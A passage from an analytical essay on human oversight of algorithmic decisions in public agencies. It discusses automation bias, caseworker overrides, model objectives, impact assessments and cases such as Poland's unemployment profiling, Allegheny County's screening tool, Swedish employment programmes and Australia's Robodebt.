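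Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking and too little to conditions like these. Her multi-method study of the Polish system sorts the influences on frontline oversight into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The distinction matters in practice because a course on automation bias might help a caseworker who trusts the computer too much, but would do nothing for one who distrusts it and is afraid of the manager.

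The override rate also understates resistance, because caseworkers sometimes chose interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, and the software recorded the result as an ordinary acceptance. Niklas found that the computer's result was final in many offices, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

Even a caseworker with plenty of time and a supportive manager would have struggled to see the system's purpose. Under the law, help was supposed to be appropriate to a person's needs. Internal ministry documents show that officials had tuned the formula to put about 60 per cent of unemployed people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. They later changed the targets to 70 per cent and 15 per cent each. A profile therefore reflected a decision about how to spread a small budget as much as the person's needs, and nobody could discover that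 from a single file. The ministry kept the formula secret until the digital rights group Panoptykon won access to it.

Some of the scoring would have surprised a conscientious official. One question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work, and willingness to take a job without a contract counted as a good attitude, although Polish law requires a written contract. Registering to get public health insurance counted against a person, although every unemployed person had a right to it. A caseworker could change the profile of someone who had given the "wrong" answer, but the next person would face the same question. If caseworkers had changed many profiles, the ministry could have adjusted the cut-off points to restore the proportions it wanted.

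The Polish conditions are fairly common elsewhere. A caseworker with 60 files to review in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and the phone call to the cleaner might take twenty. A target for completed files makes the shortage of time worse, because accepting a score is nearly always quicker than investigating it. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance.

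Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine's work. Meanwhile the operator gets less practice. An experienced housing official may remember what ordinary claims looked like before the software arrived, but a recruit who has only seen claims scored above 70 has no such memory.

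Overseers' attention also fades, and not always through laziness. If a system has been right for months, it makes sense to use the time for something else, at least until the system goes wrong. Psychologists call the result "learned carelessness".

### How a powerless reviewer takes the blame

For a caseworker worried about keeping a job, following a score is safer than overriding it, even when the score is probably wrong. If the score does turn out to be wrong, the software is at least partly to blame and every colleague would have done the same, whereas a mistaken override leaves a typed explanation on file under one person's name. Sterz and colleagues raise a version of this problem. Having to account for decisions can make people more careful, but people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding.

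The agency is in a more comfortable position because it can praise the software for being more objective than its staff and, when critics point to errors, reply that a human makes the final decision. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which advertised its algorithm's precision but also described it as a mere "second opinion". When a decision goes wrong, a person is on record as having approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

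Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers for an inappropriate investigation. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

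Under the definition Sterz and colleagues use, people are not morally responsible for a risk they had no power to reduce. The officers had power over the arrest, so they bear some responsibility for it, but they had no power over the decision to buy the system. Investigators who look only at the last person to handle a case will keep confusing responsibility for the arrest with responsibility for the purchase. The EDPS recommends looking instead at factors such as the number of alerts a person had to handle and whether the procedures gave useful guidance.

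This criticism applies however good the reviewers are. Suppose the housing agency's caseworkers caught nearly every wrongly stopped payment. The minister could then cite their record whenever anyone complained about the system, and the decision to look only for overpayments would become harder to challenge.

### What improves review

Green considers it an open question how effective human oversight can become. Further experiments could help to answer it, but Green would rather make agencies justify a system publicly before they adopt it. The EDPS agrees that reviewers cannot make up for fundamental flaws in a system, but is more hopeful that organisations can help reviewers when the system is reasonable. It lists many measures for doing so, though the evidence for them is uneven.

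Asking reviewers to make up their own minds before they see the system's output is among the best-supported ways to improve oversight. Green, who is skeptical of oversight, cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which making a preliminary decision improved how people used algorithmic advice. People like the system less when they have to do this. It also takes time, so it suits a benefits office better than a cockpit. It might also help people question the system's objective. The housing agency could ask caseworkers to record, before the score appears, whether the tenant is getting too much, too little or the right amount. After a few months it would have its first figures on underpayment, at least for the claims in the queue.

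Training helps up to a point. In process-control experiments published in 2008, people became less prone to automation bias after they had seen the system fail during training. Warning people that the system can fail is less effective. A major 2010 review of the research found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. An agency should therefore show its caseworkers real examples of bad scores, but shouldn't treat completed training as proof of good oversight.

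Explanations can improve or worsen people's decisions. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, they chose the right treatment less often. A 2023 study found that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and the person has something to gain from being right. The two results are compatible if explanations help when they make advice easier to *check* and harm when they only make it easier to believe. "Three employers" sounds like a reason to suspect the cleaner, whereas "declared income of 1,140 against payslips of 1,140" would let the caseworker settle the matter in seconds.

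Some researchers would restrict the reviewer's choice. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with at least a given probability of containing the right one. A person picks from the set, unless it contains only one answer, in which case the system decides alone. On certain tasks people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. This may be a good way to classify images, where everyone agrees on what counts as correct. It is an odd kind of oversight for a benefits office, because it works by preventing the caseworker from giving an answer the system has ruled out.

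The EDPS also recommends the *four-eyes principle*, under which a second person confirms an important decision, either after the first person or independently at the same time. Little evidence supports this popular idea. Schikora's 2010 laboratory study *Bringing the four-eyes-principle to the lab*, which the EDPS cites, found that pairs behaved more corruptly than individuals in a game about corruption. That result may not apply to honest caseworkers reviewing claims. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Having the reviewers judge independently, without seeing each other's decisions, should reduce that risk.

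*Seeded errors* are a more direct test. Airport security staff already work with a version called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught or missed the item. Seeding also makes targets more common, which is useful because people miss more of them when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

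The housing agency could put invented claims with known answers into its queue. If caseworkers released 30 of 50 wrongly flagged claims, the agency would have an estimate of h, and a batch of correctly flagged claims would supply f. It could then work out whether its reviewers reduce or add to the number of errors, which it can't learn from an override rate. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report on the seminar in Germany, list similar measures, including how often overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, and also recommend looking at long-term results and comparing different designs. The agency would have to make sure that no test affected a real tenant's payment. It should probably also promise not to use the results against individual caseworkers, so that they don't have another reason to be afraid.

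Whoever designs a test with seeded errors decides what counts as an error. If the agency seeds its queue with hidden overpayments and false alarms, caseworkers will get better at telling them apart. If it also seeds cases of tenants who are receiving too little, it will find out whether caseworkers notice. Adding those cases costs hardly any more, but someone has to think that underpayment is worth testing for.

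Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should plan for overseers who are biased, mistaken or self-interested. He borrowed the idea from theories of democracy, which treat elections and courts as a kind of organised distrust. Overseers would serve for limited terms or rotate, so they don't grow too close to the agency or its supplier. They would decide in groups and have narrow mandates. People could take them to court, and the public could see whether anyone had tested their performance. The organisation would also have to justify the system in a detailed report on why it is necessary, what its goals are and what it should achieve.

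The support for this plan comes from political theory and experience with other institutions, and nobody has yet compared agencies that follow it with agencies that don't. Laux himself says it would not guarantee a system without risk. The EDPS warns that such arrangements may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. The Joint Research Centre's study lends this warning some support, because the professionals in it put their company's interests first without being told to. Several overseers from the same office may likewise share an idea of what the office is for. But an outsider could at least learn from the written justification which goal the agency claims to be pursuing. An auditor on a two-year term could compare that goal with the model's target variable and ask why an agency that promised to pay everyone the right amount was using the model to search for overpayments.

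## When caseworkers disagree with the objective itself

Suppose the housing caseworker no longer doubts particular scores but thinks the agency should look for underpayments too. The caseworker can still only override a score, which releases one payment. The next tenant with three employers will get much the same score, because the model still predicts overpayments. The override may even make the model slightly better at predicting them, which is the objective the caseworker disputes. The agency will probably record the cleaner's claim as a false alarm, and the claim will become another example of a case without an overpayment when the supplier retrains the model.

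Overrides also leave a misleading record. A manager who sees many of them may conclude that the caseworker distrusts the software or breaks the rules. Researchers often make a similar assumption when they treat following a tool's advice as a measure of trust in it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, object that trust and compliance differ wherever a tool's objective leaves out some of the costs and benefits of the decision. A caseworker may fully trust the housing software to estimate the chance of an overpayment and still think that something else matters more in this case. The override rate combines overrides made for that reason with those that correct the software's errors, reflect prejudice or result from accidental clicks.

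### A policy owner and a caseworker with different priorities

Tschiatschek and colleagues relate this conflict to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party acts on another's behalf but has different priorities and information. In their model, the policy owner chooses the algorithm A with the highest F(A), which is success at the main aim plus a weighted sum of social statistics.

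In the model, a jobseeker has a state S, meaning everything that is true of that person. The algorithm receives only the recorded features X. From these it produces a prediction P, such as the chance of finding work within three months, and a recommended treatment T̃, such as a training course. The caseworker also has access to some of the information missing from X, denoted H, and then chooses the treatment T that the jobseeker receives. H might include the jobseeker's plan to move to another city, which would help the caseworker decide well, or the jobseeker's appearance, which could prejudice the decision.

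To keep control of the result, the policy owner could let caseworkers change at most a share ε of the recommendations, but Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that this may not be enough. A policy owner who ignores those changes can still pick the wrong algorithm. Suppose one algorithm has an F of 10 if everybody follows it, but only 4 if caseworkers change the 5 per cent of decisions that matter most. Another has an F of 8 and never falls below 7. A cautious policy owner would choose the second algorithm, using the rule

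A* = the A with the highest value of min F(π), for π in Π(A).

Here π is a complete set of final decisions, Π(A) contains every such set that caseworkers could produce from A's recommendations, and "min" selects the worst of them.

But "worst" means worst by the policy owner's own values. If the housing minister's F has no term for underpayments, a caseworker who spends the afternoon finding them doesn't raise F and probably lowers it a little, because fewer files get done. The model shows clearly how caseworkers can frustrate a policy, but it treats the policy owner's values as fixed, so it cannot show that a caseworker has noticed something missing from them.

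### What 506 rows of housing data can show

Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrated the model with a standard Boston housing dataset of 506 rows and 13 features. They trained a classifier to predict whether homes in an area were worth more than the median, and penalised it if its predictions were related to the area's share of Black residents or its property tax rate. The policy owner's weights on these two penalties were 0.5 and 0.25. A second classifier with different weights represented the caseworker. With a wide range of other weights, its decisions differed from the policy owner's in no more than 1 per cent of rows, or about five.

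They interpret this as a transfer of power, since a caseworker who may change five decisions can in effect replace the policy owner's priorities with others. A less alarming interpretation is that five changes are enough only because both sets of priorities lead to almost the same recommendations for the other 501 rows, so replacing one set with the other makes little difference to the outcome. The result is better evidence that one can infer almost nothing about a caseworker's priorities from a low override rate.

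In another experiment, the simulated caseworkers corrected randomly chosen decisions to match what had actually happened in the data. Each correction made a decision more accurate, but the two fairness statistics got worse as the corrections accumulated, because the data contained the patterns that the penalties were meant to counteract. The same could happen in an employment service that wants to give more training to a group that employers have treated badly. An experienced adviser who changes the service's recommendations to match past results would unintentionally undo part of the policy.

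The last experiment concerned caseworkers who each see only part of the population. For example, suppose a service wants women and men to get training at the same rate. One office has 80 women and 20 men and gives places to 10 per cent of each. Another has 20 women and 80 men and gives places to half of each. Both offices treat the sexes equally, yet across the service 18 of 100 women and 42 of 100 men get a place, a gap that neither office could discover from its own files.

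The experiment supports the point only weakly. When simulated local caseworkers corrected individual decisions, the penalty for racial composition rose from 6.65 to 7.99. When they pursued the policy owner's values within their own area, it fell to 5.94, while the penalty for the tax rate rose from 3.40 to 3.88. The standard errors are about 0.6 for the racial penalty and 0.3 for the tax penalty, so chance could account for much of these changes. Accuracy on new data was between 45 and 55 per cent, about what random guessing would give, since half the areas are above the median by construction.

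These experiments on a toy dataset show that accurate or well-meant local changes can work against a policy, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does. The rows describe areas, and nobody in them receives any treatment. The classifier also has fixed weights, whereas caseworkers get tired, talk to colleagues and learn from meeting jobseekers.

### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

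Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has given researchers unusual access to the people who use its system. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. In August 2016 the county began giving both a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the two models in the first version. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would be in foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Workers saw one score, the highest that either model gave any child in the report. If the foster-care score was 18 or more,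 the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and only a supervisor could decide against an investigation. Between August 2016 and May 2018, 29 per cent of the children in cases open to the workers' judgment had a score that high.

Both target variables stand in for abuse and partly measure how other people respond to a family, because a teacher or neighbour decides whether to make another report and the authorities decide whether to remove a child. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers knew that the tool's predictions did not match what they were trying to decide, and the mismatch still caused tension after half a decade.

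Caseworkers seem to have been more concerned with the present. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study by Cheng and colleagues, quotes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". De-Arteaga and colleagues list other considerations that the score does not settle, including what the caller said, how recently the county had investigated the family and what resources it had. Even a perfectly accurate forecast about foster care in two years' time would not determine whether somebody should visit this week.

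This makes the workers' accuracy hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted re-referral and foster care better than the workers did, so by that measure many of the workers' disagreements with it were mistakes. But the interviews indicated that workers were aiming for fundamentally different outcomes, and a test based on the tool's targets can't show whether a worker predicted those targets badly or judged a different outcome well.

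There is firmer evidence that workers could recognise a wrong output. For some time after the launch, a technical fault fed incorrect values into the model, often zeros in place of actual records. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as those on the workers' screens, or close to them. Where the displayed score was wrong, workers were less likely to follow it, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is encouraging, given how many laboratory studies have found automation bias. However, the finding concerns faulty scores, and even a correct score would still have been a forecast of re-referral or foster care.

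The workers' disagreements also affected racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had always followed the tool between August 2016 and July 2018, the share of reported Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The 20-point figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone. Compared with the years before the tool, Cheng and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap, while De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities. A smaller gap is not necessarily a better result, since one group of children may be at greater risk.

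Even if the workers were right every time, they were correcting the tool's results one family at a time, and would have to continue for as long as its target stayed the same. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, call such effort "repair work". They spent two years observing a child welfare agency where caseworkers did it on top of their normal duties and under time pressure. They also cite a finding that Allegheny's call screeners, who had been told very little about how their tool worked, made a shared "game" of trying to learn more about it.

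Caseworkers who repeatedly disagree with a tool's scores do not necessarily challenge the tool itself. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the algorithm relied too much on old data and certain risk factors and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match the score. These criticisms concern the tool's design and apply to every family it scores, yet the study found no "principled resistance" to such tools. Perhaps caseworkers have little reason to campaign against a tool when they can set its scores aside.

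Allegheny introduced a second version of its tool in November 2018 and was still using the tool in 2022. The second version no longer used receipt of public assistance as a predictor and added birth records, and Kawakami and colleagues describe its score as the risk of foster placement. By 2022, Los Angeles County and Illinois had dropped similar commercial tools after brief trials because of high error rates and secrecy, though Los Angeles later began introducing a new one from Allegheny's designers. According to Saxena and Guha, Oregon abandoned its tool in June 2022. In each case the decision to stop belonged to the agency or government in charge of the programme, and staff could not have ended the tool's use by overriding it, however often they did so.

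### Need and efficiency at the Swedish employment service

Sweden's public employment service has two goals that can conflict. It has to give priority to people at risk of long-term unemployment, and it has to raise employment overall. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, combines the two by writing the value of giving somebody a place on a programme as

value = α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)γ

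Here y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, so 1 − y₀ measures need. The programme raises that chance by γ. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much need counts relative to efficiency.

Suppose Anna has a 20 per cent chance of finding work without help, and a programme would raise it by 2 percentage points. Björn has a 50 per cent chance, and the programme would raise it by 15 points. Anna should get the place if α is above about 0.3, and Björn should if it is lower. The Swedish algorithm estimates only y₀, so it always puts Anna first. Ranking people by y₀ is right for any number of places only if those with the worst prospects always gain the most, which Rambjer considers unlikely. A caseworker could therefore, in principle, improve on the algorithm without being any better at predicting who will find work.

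Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The caseworkers saw the algorithm's recommendation but not the underlying score, and on average they departed from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases. Jobseekers book their first meeting online and cannot choose their caseworker. The service assigns caseworkers to meetings practically at random, so differences in results between one caseworker's jobseekers and another's mostly reflect the caseworkers' decisions.

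Rambjer measured how well caseworkers targeted need by looking at the people they left to search for work alone. If many of these people found jobs, the caseworker had probably kept the programmes for those who needed them. The employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. Only one caseworker in five did better than the algorithm.

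Total employment also fell when caseworkers departed from the recommendations, so they do not appear to have gained efficiency at the expense of need. After six months, the share of jobseekers in full-time work was 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker with the average rate of departures than for one who always followed the recommendation. After twelve months the difference in employment was smaller and could have been due to chance, but cumulative earnings were still around 3 per cent lower.

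Some departures did work well. Caseworkers had to record a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, a programme of coaching and job referrals. For the people they sent to search alone instead, Rambjer could compare the employment rate under each reason with the rate expected if caseworkers had chosen people at random, about 56 per cent.

| Recorded reason for leaving the person to search alone | Jobseekers | Employment compared with random choice, in percentage points |
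|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Has a good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already gets help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

Discretion helped when the caseworker knew something the algorithm didn't, such as that a person would start a job the next month. Giving way to people who refused help had much worse results, though a caseworker may have thought it wrong to force them. The rows about company boards and help from elsewhere need more care, because both circumstances are on the service's own list of reasons for ineligibility. A caseworker who applied that list was following official policy, but still looks worse by this measure than one who ignored it.

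Such cases cannot explain the whole result, because most departures from the algorithm gave a programme to someone it would have left to search alone. Caseworkers did not have to record a reason for these decisions. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction is unlikely to be the only cause and that caseworkers were probably trying, without success, to achieve some other goal, perhaps efficiency. The benefits of training can take more than a year to appear, so their decisions might look better in a longer study.

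The caseworkers did narrow one gap between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16 per cent of immigrants and 7 per cent of the Swedish-born, a larger difference than their job prospects seemed to justify. The caseworkers' figures were 15 and 13 per cent. Rambjer counts this as an improvement in fairness, but the caseworkers' departures from the algorithm's recommendations also reduced employment among the Swedish-born. The estimates for immigrants are too imprecise to show whether their employment rose or fell.

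The Swedish caseworkers had good reason to think the algorithm's objective was incomplete, because it did not estimate how much each jobseeker would gain from a programme. But they were not necessarily good at estimating this themselves. A caseworker never learns what would have happened to the same jobseeker without the programme, and so has little chance to improve. In April 2023 the service introduced a more accurate algorithm and let caseworkers override it freely, without the committee approval that some overrides had previously required.

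### Do officials have a right to resist an objective?

Officials settled conflicts between policy goals long before they had software. Saxena and colleagues draw on Lipsky's theory of street-level bureaucrats, the police officers, teachers and social workers who deal with the public and must interpret policy to apply it. A law may require them to help those in greatest need, spend public money well and respect people's wishes, without specifying what to do when these goals conflict. They decide case by case, using professional knowledge and their own value judgments. When an algorithm is used, the choice of target variable settles the conflict in advance.

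On this view, a caseworker who departs from the software is not necessarily defying the legislature, and may be the only person still applying the part of the policy that the target left out. The housing minister promised everyone the right amount, so an official who tops up an underpaid tenant keeps that promise more faithfully than one who follows the model. It would be odd to defend the model on democratic grounds if the minister never knew what it predicted.

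But if 892 caseworkers each follow their own priorities, the service in effect has 892 policies. A jobseeker's treatment then depends on which caseworker takes the meeting, and neither the jobseeker nor the voters can see that caseworker's priorities. A kind official can use this freedom to help the cleaner, but a prejudiced one can use it to pass over somebody else. Tschiatschek and colleagues hold that only the policy owner should have the power to set long-term goals. Their two-office problem gives a practical reason for this, because some goals are visible only across the whole service. The Swedish results also show that confident, experienced people can make outcomes worse on both goals.

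Suppose the minister had announced in parliament that the agency would look for overpayments first. A caseworker who thought this heartless and released every stopped payment in protest would be replacing a lawful decision by an accountable minister with the preference of someone nobody elected. The caseworker can fairly argue against the policy, ask for a transfer or correct every score that is wrong by the policy's own criteria, but should not quietly run a different scheme. This reasoning does not cover an unlawful objective, because a minister has no authority to order officials to discriminate.

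Whether a caseworker should respect the objective depends largely on whether anyone with authority chose it. If the supplier picked overpayments because those were the records it had, there is no democratic decision for the caseworker to respect. But the caseworker cannot tell from their own position whether the objective was chosen deliberately or by accident.

### Making the policy owner answer

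An agency could remove that uncertainty by letting caseworkers put an objection on record and requiring the policy owner to answer it. Caseworkers would keep applying the lawful policy in the meantime and could still override individual scores. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose part of this. They want organisations to set clear limits on what caseworkers may change, review the reasons when someone often departs from the recommendations, and interview caseworkers if the number of changes is large. They also ask policy owners to state their values openly. But their review only compares the caseworkers' intentions with the policy owner's goals, while a duty to answer would also require the policy owner to reconsider those goals in light of the caseworkers' reasons.

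The Swedish records suggest that reasons are worth collecting. Caseworkers wrote free text for 86 per cent of the 3,161 departures with a recorded reason, although they could have picked from a list of eight. Rambjer sorted these answers by hand and found which considerations the algorithm lacked and which of the caseworkers' reasons predicted success. The override rate of 13.5 per cent would not have shown either. But the answers came from a minority of the departures, so the service learned least about the most common kind of disagreement.

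The form would need to separate two complaints that an override button merges. One box could read "The score is wrong for this person" and another "The score is right, but we are asking the wrong question". A caseworker should be able to tick the second without overriding the score. Objecting should also take no more effort than agreeing. Polish job centre staff had to justify a profile only when they changed it, and they rarely changed one. If an objection counts against a caseworker's targets or goes first to a manager who dislikes conflict, the agency will receive very few and may conclude that caseworkers are content.

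A team could collect individual objections and look for patterns. Suppose caseworkers review 1,000 claims in a month and tick the second box on 80 of them, and in 50 of those they mention tenants who seem to be getting too little. This would justify asking the minister for a written answer by a fixed date, though it would not prove that the objective is wrong, because caseworkers influence one another and may object to whatever makes their work harder. The minister could change what the model predicts, order a check of a random sample of claims, or refuse and explain why overpayments come first.

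A duty to answer caseworkers' objections is deliberately weaker than a power to change the objective, because officials should not have a veto over lawful policy. It still requires a named person to decide on the objective and give reasons, where before it may have been a supplier's default. Critics could reasonably say that a minister will sign whatever reply the department drafts, and that caseworkers will stop objecting after two or three polite refusals. Publishing the objections together with the answers would make an empty reply more embarrassing.

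The evidence for this is indirect. The Swedish service collected reasons to explain particular decisions, and its records do not show what happens when a senior official has to respond to those reasons. Caseworkers' objections will also leave out underpaid tenants whose claims never reach the queue.

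## How institutions can challenge an objective before and after adoption

A duty to answer caseworkers takes effect only once the software is running, after the agency has paid for it and trained its staff. Asking what a model should predict costs much less before anyone builds it. But at that stage nobody has lost a payment or complained, so the question may never come up unless the law requires someone to ask it.

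### Green's two stages

Green doubts that individual reviewers can reliably correct an algorithm, so he would make the agency defend its decision to use one. Before using the algorithm, the agency would have to justify it with evidence in a written report and get the report approved by the public or a democratically accountable body.

The report has to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses cross a "red line", and the agency must drop them however accurate the software is. Green puts police facial recognition in this group. For other uses, whether an algorithm belongs depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Discretion matters most where goals are ambiguous or conflict, and an official has to balance a prediction against other considerations. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness,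 and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. It also predicts an outcome that the agency can measure validly, instead of relying on a bad proxy.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only humans, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only humans, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

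If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they perform together. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and harms nobody, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if officials decide better with it and can provide the oversight expected of them. It should then keep monitoring how officials use the algorithm, since this can change over the years.

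Green's local model for the approval stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance, a city department that wants surveillance technology must give the city council a public report on the technology's uses, impacts and governance. The council discusses the report at an open meeting and approves or rejects the proposal. Green suggests notice-and-comment for state and federal agencies. In this American procedure, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

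These procedures differ in who can reject a proposal. The Cambridge council can stop a project, but in notice-and-comment the agency makes the final decision, and a critic who loses has to persuade a court that the agency ignored the comments. A housing agency committed to its model could respond to 500 objections and still adopt it.

Under Green's proposal, an agency might have to drop its project or predict something else. The housing agency would have to show that overpayments found in old checks are a valid measure of whether tenants receive the right amount. It could not, so it would have to collect data on underpayments or stop claiming that the model helps keep the minister's promise. It could also rewrite the goal as "recovering public money", for which the same data might be good enough. The council would then have to decide whether that is a good goal while voting on a finished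 proposal. Green says in a footnote that the public should ideally take part earlier, when the agency is considering which uses of algorithms are worth exploring.

### Impact assessments and early deliberation

Several governments already require an assessment before a public body uses an algorithm. Green compared these rules with the proposal in 2022 and found that they mostly covered the algorithm's trustworthiness. None required tests of how people would work with the algorithm or made its adoption depend on public approval.

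Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire that a federal department completes before it puts a system into use. The answers produce a score that determines the system's impact level and the safeguards required. The department must publish the results. No score rules out a system, but a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which can refuse. The department must explain in the questionnaire why it wants to automate, so a careful official might reconsider the system's target while filling it in, but nothing obliges the department to compare targets. Departments assess themselves, and a published score does not show whether the assessment changed their plans.

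The AI Act's equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before public bodies first use most kinds of high-risk system, they will have to describe how they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it might do, who will oversee it and what they will do if the harm occurs. They then notify the market surveillance authority, but nobody has to approve the assessment. They describe how they will use the system in line with its *intended purpose*, so the assessment begins after the provider has settled what the system is for. A public body that finds a serious risk may decide not to use the system, but to get a different target variable it would have to ask the provider or buy another product. Like the rules on human oversight, Article 27 applies to stand-alone systems only from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how public bodies use it.

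The *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) lists questions for public agencies to discuss while an AI project is still an idea. Anna Kawakami and other researchers designed it with leaders, developers and frontline workers from four American public agencies, and with community advocates. The questions cover the project's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data, and whether the organisation could govern the system. The discussion is meant to settle whether to go ahead and under what conditions, so deciding not to build the system, or to have it predict something else, is an ordinary result. The housing agency's caseworkers could have said in such a discussion that nobody had ever recorded underpayments. But the guidebook is voluntary, and an agency head who dislikes the conclusion can ignore it. The research behind it established what participants wanted from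 the discussion, but did not establish whether agencies that hold one build better systems.

### Why judges look at legality and reasons

After a system is adopted, the job of challenging its objective falls mostly to existing institutions. An auditor can compare what the system achieves with what the minister promised. An ombudsman can investigate complaints and recommend changes, but usually cannot impose them. A parliament can change the goal itself by amending the statute or refusing funding, if it has the votes and knows what the system does. Courts can declare a system unlawful, but they rarely rule on its goal.

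A judge can decide whether the housing agency counted the right income by comparing its calculation with the statute that defines which income counts. But no legal text sets out whether wrongly stopping a tenant's payment is 2.3 times as bad as missing an overpayment, as the agency's threshold implies. A judge also has a weaker claim to decide that than a minister whom voters can remove.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) adds that governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public find the experts' work hard to follow. American law responded by making agencies keep records and give reasons, which a generalist can check without redoing the analysis. Even when courts look at the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during deliberations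 in *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The Supreme Court has since stopped deferring to agencies on what the law means, which makes it easier to challenge a system's legality but not its priorities.

A duty to give reasons can expose a bad objective. An agency that has to explain in court why it ignores underpayments may discover that nobody had a reason. However, this depends on a case reaching a judge and on officials telling the truth about what the system does. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, neither condition was met for about four years.

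### Robodebt

Robodebt looked for overpayments of welfare benefits, much as the invented housing agency does, but it used simple arithmetic rather than a trained model. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services divided a person's annual earnings, taken from tax office records, evenly among the fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they could not.

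Suppose someone earned A$13,000 between July and December, at A$1,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and lived on unemployment benefit until the end of June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is A$500 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported earning nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefit, but the average makes it look as if they hid A$500 each time. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of such rules), the department would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, even though the person owes nothing.

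Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and few people on benefits do. According to the policy blog Austaxpolicy, about 500,000 people began receiving Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, in the 2015–16 financial year, and 325,000 stopped. The department also looked for debts going back to 2010–11, so people might need payslips from a job they had left six years earlier.

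Government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, sought legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services sent the social services minister, Scott Morrison, a brief on the proposal. The Royal Commission later found that this brief acknowledged the need to change the law, but that the submission a cabinet committee approved on 25 March disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

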